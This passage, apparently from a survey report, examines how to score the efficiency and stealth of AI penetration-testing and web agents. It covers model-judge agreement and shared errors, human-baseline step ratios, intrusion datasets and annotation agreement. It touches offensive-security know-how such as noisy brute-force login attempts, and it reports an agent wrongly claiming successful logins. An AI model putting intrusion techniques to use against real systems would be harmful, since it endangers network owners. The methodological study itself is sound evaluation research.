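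Judges can also reach the same verdict because of different actions. One judge may fail a run for repeated requests and another for a changed record, and the two count as agreeing. The prompt makes this more likely, because the rubric covers one dimension but the question asks whether the agent committed "any operational stealth failures". On a task about leaked passwords, a judge that follows the question could fail an agent for noise, while a judge that follows the rubric would pass it. The judges name a dimension and give a reason for each verdict, so Dawson and Wood could also measure how often those match.

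Even a perfect match would not provide a redundancy rate, because each verdict covers a whole run, as in PentestJudge.

### When judges share mistakes

A majority vote of three judges corrects one judge's mistake only if the other two don't make it, and a mistake that all three make raises kappa. Researchers need trusted labels to measure how often judges share a mistake, and none of StealthBench's 771 runs has a human label. The 11 incidents that Dawson and Wood verified by hand are all failures, so researchers can't use them to measure how often a panel fails a clean run.

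Two studies outside security measured shared mistakes directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. One of their panels consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also on StealthBench's panel, together with Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated (0 means that errors coincide only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that the judges always err together) and turned the result into a number of effective votes:

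effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On a set of 400 comparisons, r was 0.56, so the three judges counted as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The judges come from three companies, so choosing them from different companies evidently doesn't make their errors independent.

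Hossain and colleagues caution that effective votes measure lost information and don't predict the accuracy of a majority. The majority was right on 93.3% of those 400 comparisons, compared with 92% for the average judge. On a second set, about safety, the majority was right 68.0% of the time and the average judge was right 71% of the time. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six frontier models roughly doubled the effective votes on the first set, from 1.88 to 3.83, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

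In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar loss with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled every item. The nine models supplied about 2.2 effective votes, and their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. If StealthBench's 677 unanimous verdicts were also wrong 9.1% of the time, about 62 of them would be errors.

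That number is only an illustration, because judging sentences is a very different task from grading intrusion traces. People disagree on many of Kohli's items, whereas a rubric may make a stealth failure easier to recognise. But the rubric may also mislead every judge at once, as the wording about brute force misled several of the stronger models in PentestJudge.

### Judges that are also contestants

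All three of StealthBench's judges are also among the eight agents. Dawson and Wood acknowledge that models with similar training may share blind spots, but say the judges aren't told which agent produced a trace. They present the judges' high agreement as evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

The results show no obvious favouritism. The panel failed between 42% and 45% of the solves by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, giving them the three highest reckless solve rates. *SecRespond*, which also used three model judges, found that none gave noticeably higher scores to its own model family. An error shared by agents and judges would be harder to detect. If an agent and a judge both treat a second broad scan as normal practice, the judge will pass it for every agent, so comparing agents will not reveal the error.

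Comparable studies have asked people to check at least a sample of the scores. In *SecRespond*, any two judges gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints. A security expert then graded traces at 60 randomly chosen checkpoints without seeing the judges' results, and the expert's scores were within one point of the judges' on 98% of them. These judges, who had more than two grades to choose from, agreed with each other less often than StealthBench's, but there is better evidence that their scores are right.

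*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* offers a closer precedent for intrusion traces. Its two model judges decided whether an agent had earned each flag by exploiting the target. Security researchers then judged a 10% sample (92 cases) again without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and with 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without a demonstrated exploit. Reporting the two rates separately shows which kind of verdict is less reliable, a difference that a pooled rate would hide.

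Dawson and Wood plan several of the same improvements. They want to have security practitioners label runs, use judges from model families that aren't being tested, run a larger trial with 17 judge models, and use 50 to 100 source traces. They also plan to score individual actions and check whether real monitoring software detects the failures that the judges report. The July 2026 version includes none of these changes.

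Cost is a likely reason for starting without human labels. PentestJudge's figures imply that expert grading costs roughly $94 per trace. At that rate, grading a tenth of the runs would cost about $7,200, around 20 times the cost of all of StealthBench. The real price would probably be lower, because StealthBench limits agents to 50 turns and PentestJudge's traces averaged 138 tool calls. An evaluator with less money could start with the 93 runs on which the judges split and a random sample of unanimous runs from the noise tasks. The unanimous runs are needed because any mistake that all three judges share would be among them.

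## Dividing an agent's steps by a human's

Labelling every action requires experts, or judges checked against experts. A simpler approach is to record a skilled human doing the same task and compare the agent's action count with the human's. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide whether any particular scan was necessary, but must still choose which human and which attempt to use, and what counts as an action. These choices can change the result severalfold.

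Recordings of humans performing intrusion tasks are still scarce, so the best-developed evidence comes from computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing.

### The efficiency ratio

efficiency ratio = A / H

The ratio A/H divides the agent's action count, A, by the human reference count on the same task, H. A ratio of 2 means that the agent took twice as many actions as the human reference. Some works put the agent's count in the denominator instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, divides the length of the shortest successful trace by the length of the agent's trace, so the best score is 1.

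Suppose three experts complete the task from the earlier 20-action trace in 12, 15 and 18 actions. The median is 15, so the agent's ratio is 20/15, or 1.33. It would be 1.67 against the shortest expert trace and 1.11 against the longest.

Nine of the agent's actions were redundant. Without them the ratio is 11/15, or 0.73, and the agent looks better than the median expert. That comparison is unfair because it removes redundant actions from the agent's trace but not from the experts' traces. If each expert trace also contained three redundant actions, removing them would lower the median to 12 and the ratio would be 0.92.

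The ratio is also a poor measure of waste. This agent took 33% more actions than the median expert, but 45% of its actions were redundant. It kept its total down partly by putting 2,000 password guesses into one command.

Averaging ratios over several tasks causes another problem. If an agent takes half as many actions as the human on one task and twice as many on another, its average ratio is (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25, so it looks less efficient than the human. But the average of H/A is also 1.25, which makes the human look less efficient than the agent. Logarithms avoid this contradiction:

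log ratio = log(A / H) = log A − log H

The logs of 0.5 and 2 cancel out, so the average log ratio is 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. The median ratio is another option, and a single very long run has little effect on it.

Evaluators can also report the share of runs that succeed within H, 2H and 3H actions. With an H of 15, the 20-action run exceeds the first limit but meets the other two. These shares are easy to understand, but a run of 16 actions counts the same as a run of 30.

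### Scores that include failed runs

An efficiency ratio means little for a failed run, since an agent that gives up after two actions would look very efficient. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, dealt with this problem for robots and simulated agents that have to find their way to a place. Their measure is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

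SPL = average over all runs of S × l / max(p, l)

S is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, p is how far the agent travelled, and l is the length of the shortest path to the goal. An agent scores 0.5 if it succeeds in half its runs by the shortest path, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. If it succeeds in half its runs and travels twice as far as necessary, it scores 0.25.

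If we count actions instead of distance and set l to the length of the shortest expert trace, the 20-action run scores 12/20, or 0.60. If the agent failed a second run of the same task, its average would be 0.30.

Anderson and colleagues consider 0.5 a good score in a complex, unfamiliar environment, and suggest measuring people to calibrate the scale. The three invented experts would score 1, 0.80 and 0.67, an average of 0.82. The agent's 0.60 is therefore closer to human performance than to a perfect score of 1.

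A program can calculate the shortest path through a simulated building from a map, but nobody can easily do that for an intrusion, so the shortest expert trace is only the best anyone has recorded. It also tends to get shorter as evaluators record more experts, which lowers every agent's score. The median doesn't have this tendency. The max in the formula limits the score to 1, so an agent that needed only 10 actions would score no better than one that needed 12.

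SPL has known weaknesses in its original field. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that it doesn't penalise an agent for turning in place, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes the same for pausing, since neither lengthens the path. Counting actions fixes this, because every pointless action adds one to the total. But a count of tool calls has a similar gap, because extra requests inside a single command don't increase the count.

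*ObjectNav Revisited* also warns against comparing SPL between tasks of very different lengths. One wasted action lowers the score to 0.67 on a two-action task, but only to 0.95 on a 20-action task.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, uses a harsher formula inspired by SPL. It squares H/A for each level, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 0.25 instead of 0.5. The worked trace would score (15/20)², or 0.56.

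Squaring can change which agent ranks first. Suppose one agent has H/A values of 1.0 and 0.4 on two tasks, and another has 0.72 on both. The second agent has the higher plain average (0.72 against 0.70), but the first has the higher average of squares (0.58 against 0.52).

The foundation also caps the score for each level, so that a 2-action shortcut through a 20-action level doesn't inflate an agent's whole result. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies a cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. The formula in *VISTA* (2026), a later work that uses the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring, which matches the text of *ARC-AGI-3*.

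Scoring each level separately would also be useful for intrusions. Suppose the 15-action expert took 5 actions to log in to machine B and 10 more to open the report. The agent took 10 for each part, so its ratio was 2.0 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The overall ratio of 1.33 doesn't show that the agent's five extra actions all came before the login.

### Minimal human traces in OSWorld-Human

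*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) provides a minimal human trace for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents on ordinary desktop programs. Two computer science students took the steps from sources such as forum answers where they could and worked out the rest themselves. They checked each other's traces and confirmed that each one completed its task.

The human traces, like the walkthroughs in the 2024 PentestGPT study, leave out reasonable attempts that failed, so the ratio counts an agent's exploration as excess steps.

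Each task has two reference counts. One counts every action separately, and the other counts a group of actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same view of the screen. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 single actions and 4.5 groups.

Abhyankar and colleagues scored 16 agents with a weighted efficiency score, WES:

WES⁺ = average over all tasks of r × H / A

WES = WES⁺ × (1 − average steps in failed runs / step limit)

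r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second line lowers the score of agents that use many steps on tasks they fail. The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks but had a WES of 15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with grouped actions.

The paper concludes that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. Those figures are the success rate divided by each WES, which isn't a ratio of steps because WES also includes the penalty for failed runs. If the agent's failed runs used an average of 25 of the 50 permitted steps, for example, the penalty would halve the score, so WES⁺ would be 31.2% with single actions. Successful runs would then have taken about 1.3 times the human step count, not 2.7 times, using the kind of average that WES⁺ uses.

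The penalty also depends on the step limit. If an agent's failed runs stop after 40 steps on average, a limit of 50 multiplies its score by 0.2 and a limit of 100 by 0.6, so the same behavior scores three times as high under the larger limit. Abhyankar and colleagues used each agent's own limit, which ranged from 15 to 100 steps. They consider this the fairest policy.

Even so, WES can show differences that a success rate doesn't. With a limit of 50 steps, Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 completed 34.5% of the tasks and UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed 23.7%, but UI-TARS had the higher single-action WES, at 11.0% compared with 6.6%. An evaluator would need to see the two parts of the score separately to tell whether UI-TARS was more direct when it succeeded or just gave up sooner when it failed.

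### Success within the human step count

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports shares within H, 2H and 3H for 2,910 short web tasks, such as setting a slider or filtering a table. One person did each task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording and cleaned it. The median reference trace has two steps.

The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, as percentages of all the tasks.

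| How the agent sees and controls the page | Passed | Within H | Within 2H | Within 3H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use, a richer set of browser tools | 95.2 | 56.1 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| Screenshot and a text description of the page | 89.6 | 74.7 | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| Screenshot with numbered controls | 87.1 | 73.2 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Screenshot only | 85.4 | 65.0 | 77.8 | 80.9 |

With Browser-Use, the model passed 95.2% of the tasks, but only 56.1% within the human step count. The 56.1% figure is generous because one Browser-Use step can contain up to four actions, while a step in the other three rows contains exactly one.

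The large jump from H to 2H is partly due to how short the tasks are. When H is 1, a single extra step puts the agent at 2H. An intrusion with an H of 100 would allow many small mistakes between the two limits, so evaluators shouldn't expect the same pattern.

Step counts are also a poor measure of speed. In the second and third rows, the median ratio of agent steps to human steps was 1.0, but across all models and interfaces, agents took at least 3.6 times as long as the human on the tasks they solved. Guan and colleagues still prefer action counts for measuring efficiency, because counts are more stable than durations. When they repeated some of the runs, the average action count for successful tasks changed by at most 0.4, while the average duration changed by up to 11 seconds.

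### First attempts and practised attempts

People need fewer actions once they know a task. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this by having people attempt 140 of the tasks from their main experiment, then repeat each one immediately after a reset. The main experiment compared agents on normal websites and on versions with added obstacles, such as a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server.

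On the normal websites, the median number of browser events fell from 37 on the first attempt to 26.5 on the second, and the median time fell from 75.7 seconds to 32.3. An agent that produced 37 events would have a ratio of 1.00 against the first attempt and 1.40 against the second.

Yin and colleagues use the second attempt, after cleaning, as H. They present it as an efficient reference, not as proof of the best possible route. Their protocol calls for the median A/H of successful agent runs and the shares of those runs within H, 2H and 3H. Guan and colleagues instead divide by all tasks. Gemini 3 Flash's 56.1% would become 58.9% as a share of its successes.

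*ARC-AGI-3* uses first attempts instead. Ten members of the public try each game, and H for a level is the upper median of the action counts among those who completed it. If four people finished, H is the third-lowest count. A game can qualify with only two people finishing it, so some values of H are based on very few players, and all of them exclude people who got stuck.

A human's first attempt is the fairer comparison for an agent that has never seen the network. An expert who has done the task before already knows which server holds the report, so dividing by that expert's steps would make the agent's necessary searching look like excess. Second attempts are more useful for estimating how short a trace could be. Anderson and colleagues recommend reporting how much an agent has already seen of its test environment, and evaluators should do the same for their experts.

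### How much people differ from each other

The ratio is informative only if the gap between agent and human is larger than the gap between two humans. Guan and colleagues checked this by having two more people record 278 of their tasks. Each person's action count was typically 1.05 times the median of the others'. The agents they tested on the same tasks took between 1.27 and 3.02 times the human median, so using a different person as the baseline would hardly have changed the conclusions.

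Yin and colleagues found much larger differences on their longer tasks. They had a second person record 35 of these tasks, some on the normal website and some with an obstacle. The median ratio between the two people's event counts was 1.58, and the counts were within a factor of 1.25 in only 10 of the 35 pairs. Counting raw events may exaggerate the difference, since one person may scroll more than another.

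A ratio of 1.33, as in the worked example, would be well outside the human range on the short tasks but well inside it on the longer ones. Intrusions are even longer and can usually be completed in more ways, so one expert per task is probably too few. With three experts, an evaluator can at least report the range of ratios, here 1.11 to 1.67.

Some of the variation comes from different valid routes, and in six of the 35 pairs the second person found a shorter one. If the 18-action expert in the invented example got into machine B without guessing any passwords, that trace is a poor baseline for how efficiently the agent guessed them. The evaluator could compare the agent only with experts who took the same route, but this would hide a poor choice of route. A total count avoids this decision because it doesn't require the agent to follow anyone's steps.

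Comparing the steps themselves is stricter than dividing their counts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines a redundancy rate as the share of the agent's actions that appear in no optimal trace. Under that definition, even the agent's first wrong password would be redundant. The shortest route may be noisy, so an evaluator who cares about detection should check what the actions in the 12-action trace sent to the network before treating it as the ideal.

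### Making the two counts comparable

Recordings of people contain far more detail than an agent's list of commands. If an expert typed 300 characters to enter 15 commands and the agent entered 20 commands, an evaluator who counted the expert's keystrokes would give the agent a ratio of 20/300, or 0.07.

Yin and colleagues merge consecutive keystrokes in the same field into one action, combine scrolls within 400 milliseconds of each other, and drop mouse movements that have no effect. They keep retries, checks, deliberate waits and backtracking, which an evaluator of redundant actions wants to compare. Removing these from the human trace but not the agent's would make the agent look worse than it is.

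People also do some things without leaving a trace. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports an average of 7.92 steps for people on a set of web tasks, compared with 15.02 and 20.21 for two agents. One agent's steps included instructions to extract information from the screen, which a person does by reading. Similarly, in an intrusion, an expert might scroll up to reread a scan result, while an agent might run a command to print it again.

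Combining several commands in one step distorts the ratio in the other direction. If the agent had made its first four login attempts in a single call, the worked trace would have 17 actions, and its ratio would be 1.13 instead of 1.33.

The choice of unit has an even larger effect. Suppose the agent's 20 actions sent 2,400 network requests, including the 2,005 login attempts, and the median expert sent 300. It is then correct to say both that the agent needed a third more commands than the expert and that it sent eight times as many requests.

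### Why scoring only successes can mislead

An agent that solves only easy tasks can have an excellent ratio on them. In Guan and colleagues' study, the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B passed 12.6% of the tasks using screenshots alone and 9.0% within the human step count, so 71% of its successes were within that count. GPT-5.4 passed 83.8% with screenshots and 48.1% within the human count, or 57% of its successes. By that measure, the much weaker model looks more efficient. Comparing the two on only the tasks that both solved would remove most of this effect.

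An efficiency ratio calculated only on successful runs leaves out some of the worst waste. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that had to make Bing the default search engine. It reached its limit of 100 steps after spending 72 of them in loops. In Guan and colleagues' study, 55.8% of the failed traces they analysed ended in a loop of repeated actions. An evaluator should therefore report the length of failed runs separately.

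### Efficiency without a human reference

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip across several sites. They didn't know how many steps each task required, so they couldn't use SPL. Instead, they divided the share of a task's criteria that the agent met by the number of steps it took, and averaged the result over all tasks.

| Agent | Average share of criteria met | Average steps | Efficiency per step |
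|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 41.7 | 1.12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 81.3 | 1.06% |

Jang and colleagues may well be right that agents need to become more efficient, but the top score of 1.15%, which they take as evidence, doesn't show it. A perfect agent would score 2% on a task that needs at least 50 steps and 10% on one that needs at least 10. Without a reference length, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 1.15% and 100% is waste. The average also gives more weight to short tasks, where each step changes the score more.

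The ranking also depends on whether a step is a call to the model or an action. Steps here are calls, and GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per call, while Opus 4.6 always took exactly one. Counted in actions, GPT-5.4's average would rise from 64.4 per task to roughly 131, and its efficiency would fall to about 0.57%, well below that of Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 still saved time by making fewer calls, so its lead holds for waiting time, but Opus 4.6 was more efficient in its actions on the websites.

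## Expert traces available for intrusion tasks

Evaluators of intrusion agents have much less human data to divide by than evaluators of web agents. They also use the term "human baseline" for four different things:

| Yardstick | What it is | What it can normalise |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded expert run | Every command a skilled person ran on the task, including mistakes | Actions, repeats, failed commands and time |
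| Written walkthrough | A working route that someone wrote down afterwards | Actions, but only against a route without exploration |
| Expert's time estimate | An expert's judgement of how long the task would take | Time, roughly, and the difficulty of a task |
| First solve time | How long the first team to solve a competition challenge took | Difficulty compared with other challenges in the same competition |

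Confusing an expert's recorded actions with a walkthrough can change a result a lot. The invented 20-action trace has a ratio of 1.33 against the median expert's 15 actions. A walkthrough of the same intrusion could omit every refused login and dead end and list only eight steps, which would raise the ratio to 2.5. An expert's completion time can't replace either source, because it doesn't show how many commands the expert ran.

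### Estimated times and competition times

AISI's figure of 20 human hours for The Last Ones is an estimate that indicates the task's difficulty, not a record of anyone's work. The security company SpecterOps built the ranges for AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. According to the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*, its ranges have known completion paths. Counting the steps in such a path would give only the length of a walkthrough. A time estimate also depends on who makes it, because a person who already knows the path may forget how long it takes to find.

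In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured in expert time, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If every expert time were twice as long as it should be, every model's task length would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. But if the times were right for short tasks and too long for long ones, progress would look faster than it was.

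*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applies the same approach to five sets of tasks, with expert times from half a second to 25 hours. Its author estimated these times without timing anyone.

Competitions record solve times, but these may not reflect how much effort a challenge takes. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) names Cybench and NYU CTF Bench as two test suites that use first solve times. A first solve time is that of the fastest team, which may have had several members and may have worked on other challenges in between.

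Averages can be even harder to interpret. *AIRTBench* (2025) compares people and agents on puzzles about attacking AI systems. The human average for one puzzle is 2,439.9 hours, or more than 100 days, which can hardly be working time. On an easier puzzle, which 82% of people solved, the average was 41.6 hours, while models took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. By these figures, the models were about 1,800 to 6,200 times faster than people, but much of that gap may be time when nobody was working on the puzzle.

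*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), by the makers of an agent system called CAI, reports that CAI solved competition challenges 37% faster than elite human teams. It also compares total times for categories of challenges, which gives long challenges most of the weight. If nine challenges take 10 minutes each and a tenth takes 10 hours, the tenth accounts for 87% of the total.

### Ten professionals and several agents on one network

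Lin and colleagues come closest to having expert and agent traces of the same task. They asked ten security professionals to find vulnerabilities in a live university network of about 8,000 machines, and gave several agents the same task. Each person received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least 10 hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that assigns work to sub-agents. They ran two versions of it for 16 hours and scored only the first 10 hours. The better version outscored nine of the ten people.

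The researchers recorded the human participants' commands and output, screens, keyboard and mouse activity, and network connections, which is everything a waste scorer would need from them. They also asked participants to note why they were pursuing each target. However, they did not label wasted actions, and they plan to delete the recordings after a retention period.

Even with the recordings, an evaluator would struggle to calculate an efficiency ratio, because the task has no defined end. The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two of them reported. An evaluator could compare the commands that led to the same finding. For example, some of the professionals and one version of ARTEMIS reported that anyone could read a directory server. But an early network scan can contribute to a dozen findings, and there is no obvious way to decide how much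 of it to count toward each one.

The trace of the highest-scoring human participant is also incomplete, because it omits a lot of reconnaissance they did before receiving the machine that logged commands. Using this trace as a reference would make every agent look more wasteful.

ARTEMIS raises a different difficulty because it ran an average of 2.82 sub-agents at once. If two sub-agents scan the same machine, the second scan is redundant when the whole system counts as one agent and the first result had already reached the supervisor, but not when each sub-agent counts as a separate agent. An evaluator has to choose what counts as an agent before counting redundant actions.

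The professionals in the study also made mistakes. One noted a promising directory server in the scan results and never went back to it. Another submitted the same vulnerability twice. On an older server, people gave up when their browsers refused to load the page, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. In other cases, ARTEMIS had trouble with web pages and wrongly reported successful logins because the server had replied "200 OK", when it was only sending ARTEMIS back to the login page.

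The most useful data on noise may come from the university's IT staff, who manually approved flagged actions that the defences would normally have blocked. Counting the approvals for each person and agent would show how often the defences would have stopped each of them.

### Reference solutions

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) gives a reference length for each of 33 small intrusion tasks. This length, called the number of "gold steps", is the minimum number of commands needed for one possible efficient solution, and it ranges from 3 to 19. The paper doesn't describe these solutions as recordings of a person at work, so they are walkthroughs.

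They also divide each task into milestones, such as finding the target machine or reading the flag. GPT-4o reads the agent's log and identifies the step where the agent reached each one, and a person can correct its answers. Milestones could help locate wasted actions. If the reference solution reaches two milestones with consecutive commands and the agent takes 12 actions to get from one to the other, an annotator should look at those 12 first.

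The step limits would distort a ratio of agent steps to gold steps. Agents get 30 steps on the simpler tasks, whose gold solutions take 3 to 16 steps. A successful run can have a ratio of up to 10 on the shortest tasks but no more than 1.9 on the longest. More wasteful runs of the longest task count as failures, so the average excludes them.

Gold steps also don't measure time. On two tasks with solutions of three or four commands, the agent succeeded but chose a scan that took about an hour. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* adds that reference commands go out of date, so a scorer may not recognise a newer tool that does the same job. The paper recommends defining each sub-task by its result.

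*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with human solutions less directly. Its system, CTFJudge, has one expert write-up for each of 50 capture-the-flag challenges. One model summarises the write-up as numbered steps, and another does the same for the agent's trace. A third compares the summaries and scores the agent from 0 to 1 on six criteria, including efficiency.

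Summarising a trace before scoring it can hide waste, because a summary of the logical steps can merge ten identical commands into one. In one case study, the expert's solution had four stages and the agent's had two, and the judge called the agent's efficiency "optimal", although the number of stages in a summary is a poor guide to the number of commands.

Efficiency scores may also reflect how well the agent did overall. In each of Shao and colleagues' three case studies, the judge gave the same score for all six criteria (1, 0 and 0.75 respectively). Across all the challenges, most models did poorly on efficiency, which Shao and colleagues attribute to brute force and redundant exploration. They report no check of the judge's scores against human graders, so it is hard to know how much redundancy the judge detected.

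In *PentestEval* (2025), three penetration testers independently worked through each scenario until they succeeded, using the same task descriptions as the models. The paper turns the testers' work into reference answers for each stage of an attack. The testers' raw commands would be more useful for measuring waste, since they would provide three expert traces per scenario.

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* lists a human baseline for only one of its 18 prototypes, the one in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023). A professional tester with seven years' experience attempted the same Linux tasks as the agent. The results show whether each task was solved and separately mark runs in which the person or program found the flaw but couldn't produce the right command to exploit it. On one task the tester recognised a password from an earlier task, which distorted the baseline.

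*AEGIS* (2026) uses an imagined expert, with its researchers judging what a skilled tester with the same information would have done. In one run, the agent repeated the same exploit each time its connection died, when it could have set up a more stable connection. Under the rules proposed earlier, those repeats aren't redundant, because the agent needed to regain access, but they are noisy if it knew of the more stable option. In another case, an agent rejected an exploit because of a version number. The researchers thought an expert would have tried it, which would have meant taking more actions than the agent did.

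### Human commands without a matching agent run

The largest sets of human commands come from training courses. Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, in *Dataset*, provide 21,762 log records from 275 trainees, about 79 each. Each record contains a command with its arguments, the time, the working directory and the machine, according to another listing of the data, *Shell Commands Used by Participants of Hands-on Cybersecurity Training*.

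These fields are enough to calculate a duplicate rate. But without the output, an annotator often can't tell whether a command failed or what the trainee learned from it. Trainees are also not experts and probably repeat themselves more than experts do. *Battle Ground* (2023), which covers recording people in hacking competitions, notes that these training sessions lacked a competition's time pressure.

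*Hands-on Cybersecurity Training Behavior Data for Process Mining* covers two exercises with 52 and 42 trainees. It has fewer commands (8,160) but also contains 3,597 events that show which part of the exercise a trainee had reached. These events would help an annotator find error loops.

Red-team experiments, in which people play the attacker, offer richer recordings. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes a dataset from a cyber range that includes keystrokes, shell history, network traffic and the output of Suricata, an intrusion detection program. An evaluator could use it to check which commands set off an alert, but would still have to label the redundant actions, because the dataset's annotations concern the participants' cognitive biases.

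The Tularosa study put professional red teamers on identical copies of a simulated network for two days. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that those who believed the network contained deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. This makes it harder to label actions in human traces as redundant, since repeating a scan is reasonable for someone who suspects the first result was fake. The same would apply to an agent with reason to suspect deception.

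None of these sources reports how often skilled people take redundant actions. Without that rate, we can't tell whether an agent that wastes 20% of its actions is worse than a professional.

### The smallest study that would fill the gap

No published study appears to provide expert and agent commands for the same intrusion task and label the wasted actions in both. A small study could do this with three of AutoPenBench's longer tasks, which are public and have gold steps and milestones. Five experts who haven't seen the tasks would each attempt all three, and one agent would attempt each task five times, giving 30 traces. Every attempt would start from the same machine, with the same instructions and time limit.

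The researchers would have to change the names, addresses and passwords in the tasks, because models may have seen the published solutions in training. Each task should have different passwords so that experts can't reuse them from earlier tasks, which the tester did in *LLMs as Hackers*. Experts should work only in the terminal, because the log won't include what they do in a browser. Since a practice network contains no real users' data, the researchers could ask the experts for permission to publish every command and its output.

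Two annotators would then label every action under the same written rule, without knowing which traces came from people. Putting all the traces in one format would help hide their source, although typing mistakes would still reveal some of the human traces. The annotators should label failed runs too.

If the traces average 40 actions and each label takes a minute, labelling them all would take 40 hours. Allowing each expert two hours per task would add another 30 hours. At PentestJudge's rate of $120 an hour, labour would cost $8,400. Five experts are too few to detect a small difference in waste, but they would show roughly how much professionals vary on the same task. The researchers could also ask each expert for a time estimate before starting and compare it with the recorded time.

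## How well annotators agree

No published study appears to report how often two people agree on which actions in an intrusion trace are redundant or which are noisy.

The existing agreement figures for intrusion work are for labels other than redundancy and noise. In *PentestEval*, three testers' first annotations of how to complete each stage of an attack had a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.85, but the testers did not label wasted actions. Dawson and Wood's kappa of 0.834 measures agreement between models. Caldwell and colleagues report that PentestJudge's experts never disagreed about whole traces. Deng and colleagues' two coders settled their disagreements before publishing.

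The most relevant figure is ScopeJudge's Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, because professional testers labelled individual tool calls in that study. Noise is probably harder to label than scope, because a client can write down which machines are off limits, but an annotator has to know of a quieter alternative to call an action noisy.

### Labels for loops and repetition

Researchers who study other kinds of agent have labelled loops and repetition. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 traces from web agents and judge whether the agent looped through actions that made no progress towards the goal. A second annotator labelled some of the traces, but the published agreement of 89.3% covers only whether the agent succeeded.

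That figure is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement on loops. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared an automated verifier with human labels in three settings, and in each the two agreed less about the agent's process than about its outcome. Without a figure for human agreement on loops, Lù and colleagues' judge scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini's F1 on the loop question ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, depending on how much of the final web page it received. The best of those scores would be excellent if two experts reached only 0.70 against each other.

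MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a widely used list of agent failures, includes a category called step repetition. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (2026), Sebin, Jha and colleagues applied MAST to 310 traces of agents investigating IT outages. They found step repetition in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and note that an agent may have to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Many of those repeats wouldn't be redundant under Ding and colleagues' test. Sebin and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed on the category.

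In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) found that a model judge often mistook simple repetition for hallucination. They had the judge and a human reviewer check 225 traces from industrial maintenance tasks for claims and actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role did not support. The reviewers' guidelines include a rule that repetition alone is not a hallucination, but the judge's prompt does not. Some of these disagreements may therefore come from the difference in instructions.

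The kappa of 0.456 in that study measures agreement between the judge and one human per trace, though it is sometimes labelled as agreement between annotators. It may be too high because the reviewers' files contained the judge's verdict, although Badave and colleagues call the human review blind. Reviewers were told to ignore the verdict at first.

### Agreement after a model has written a draft

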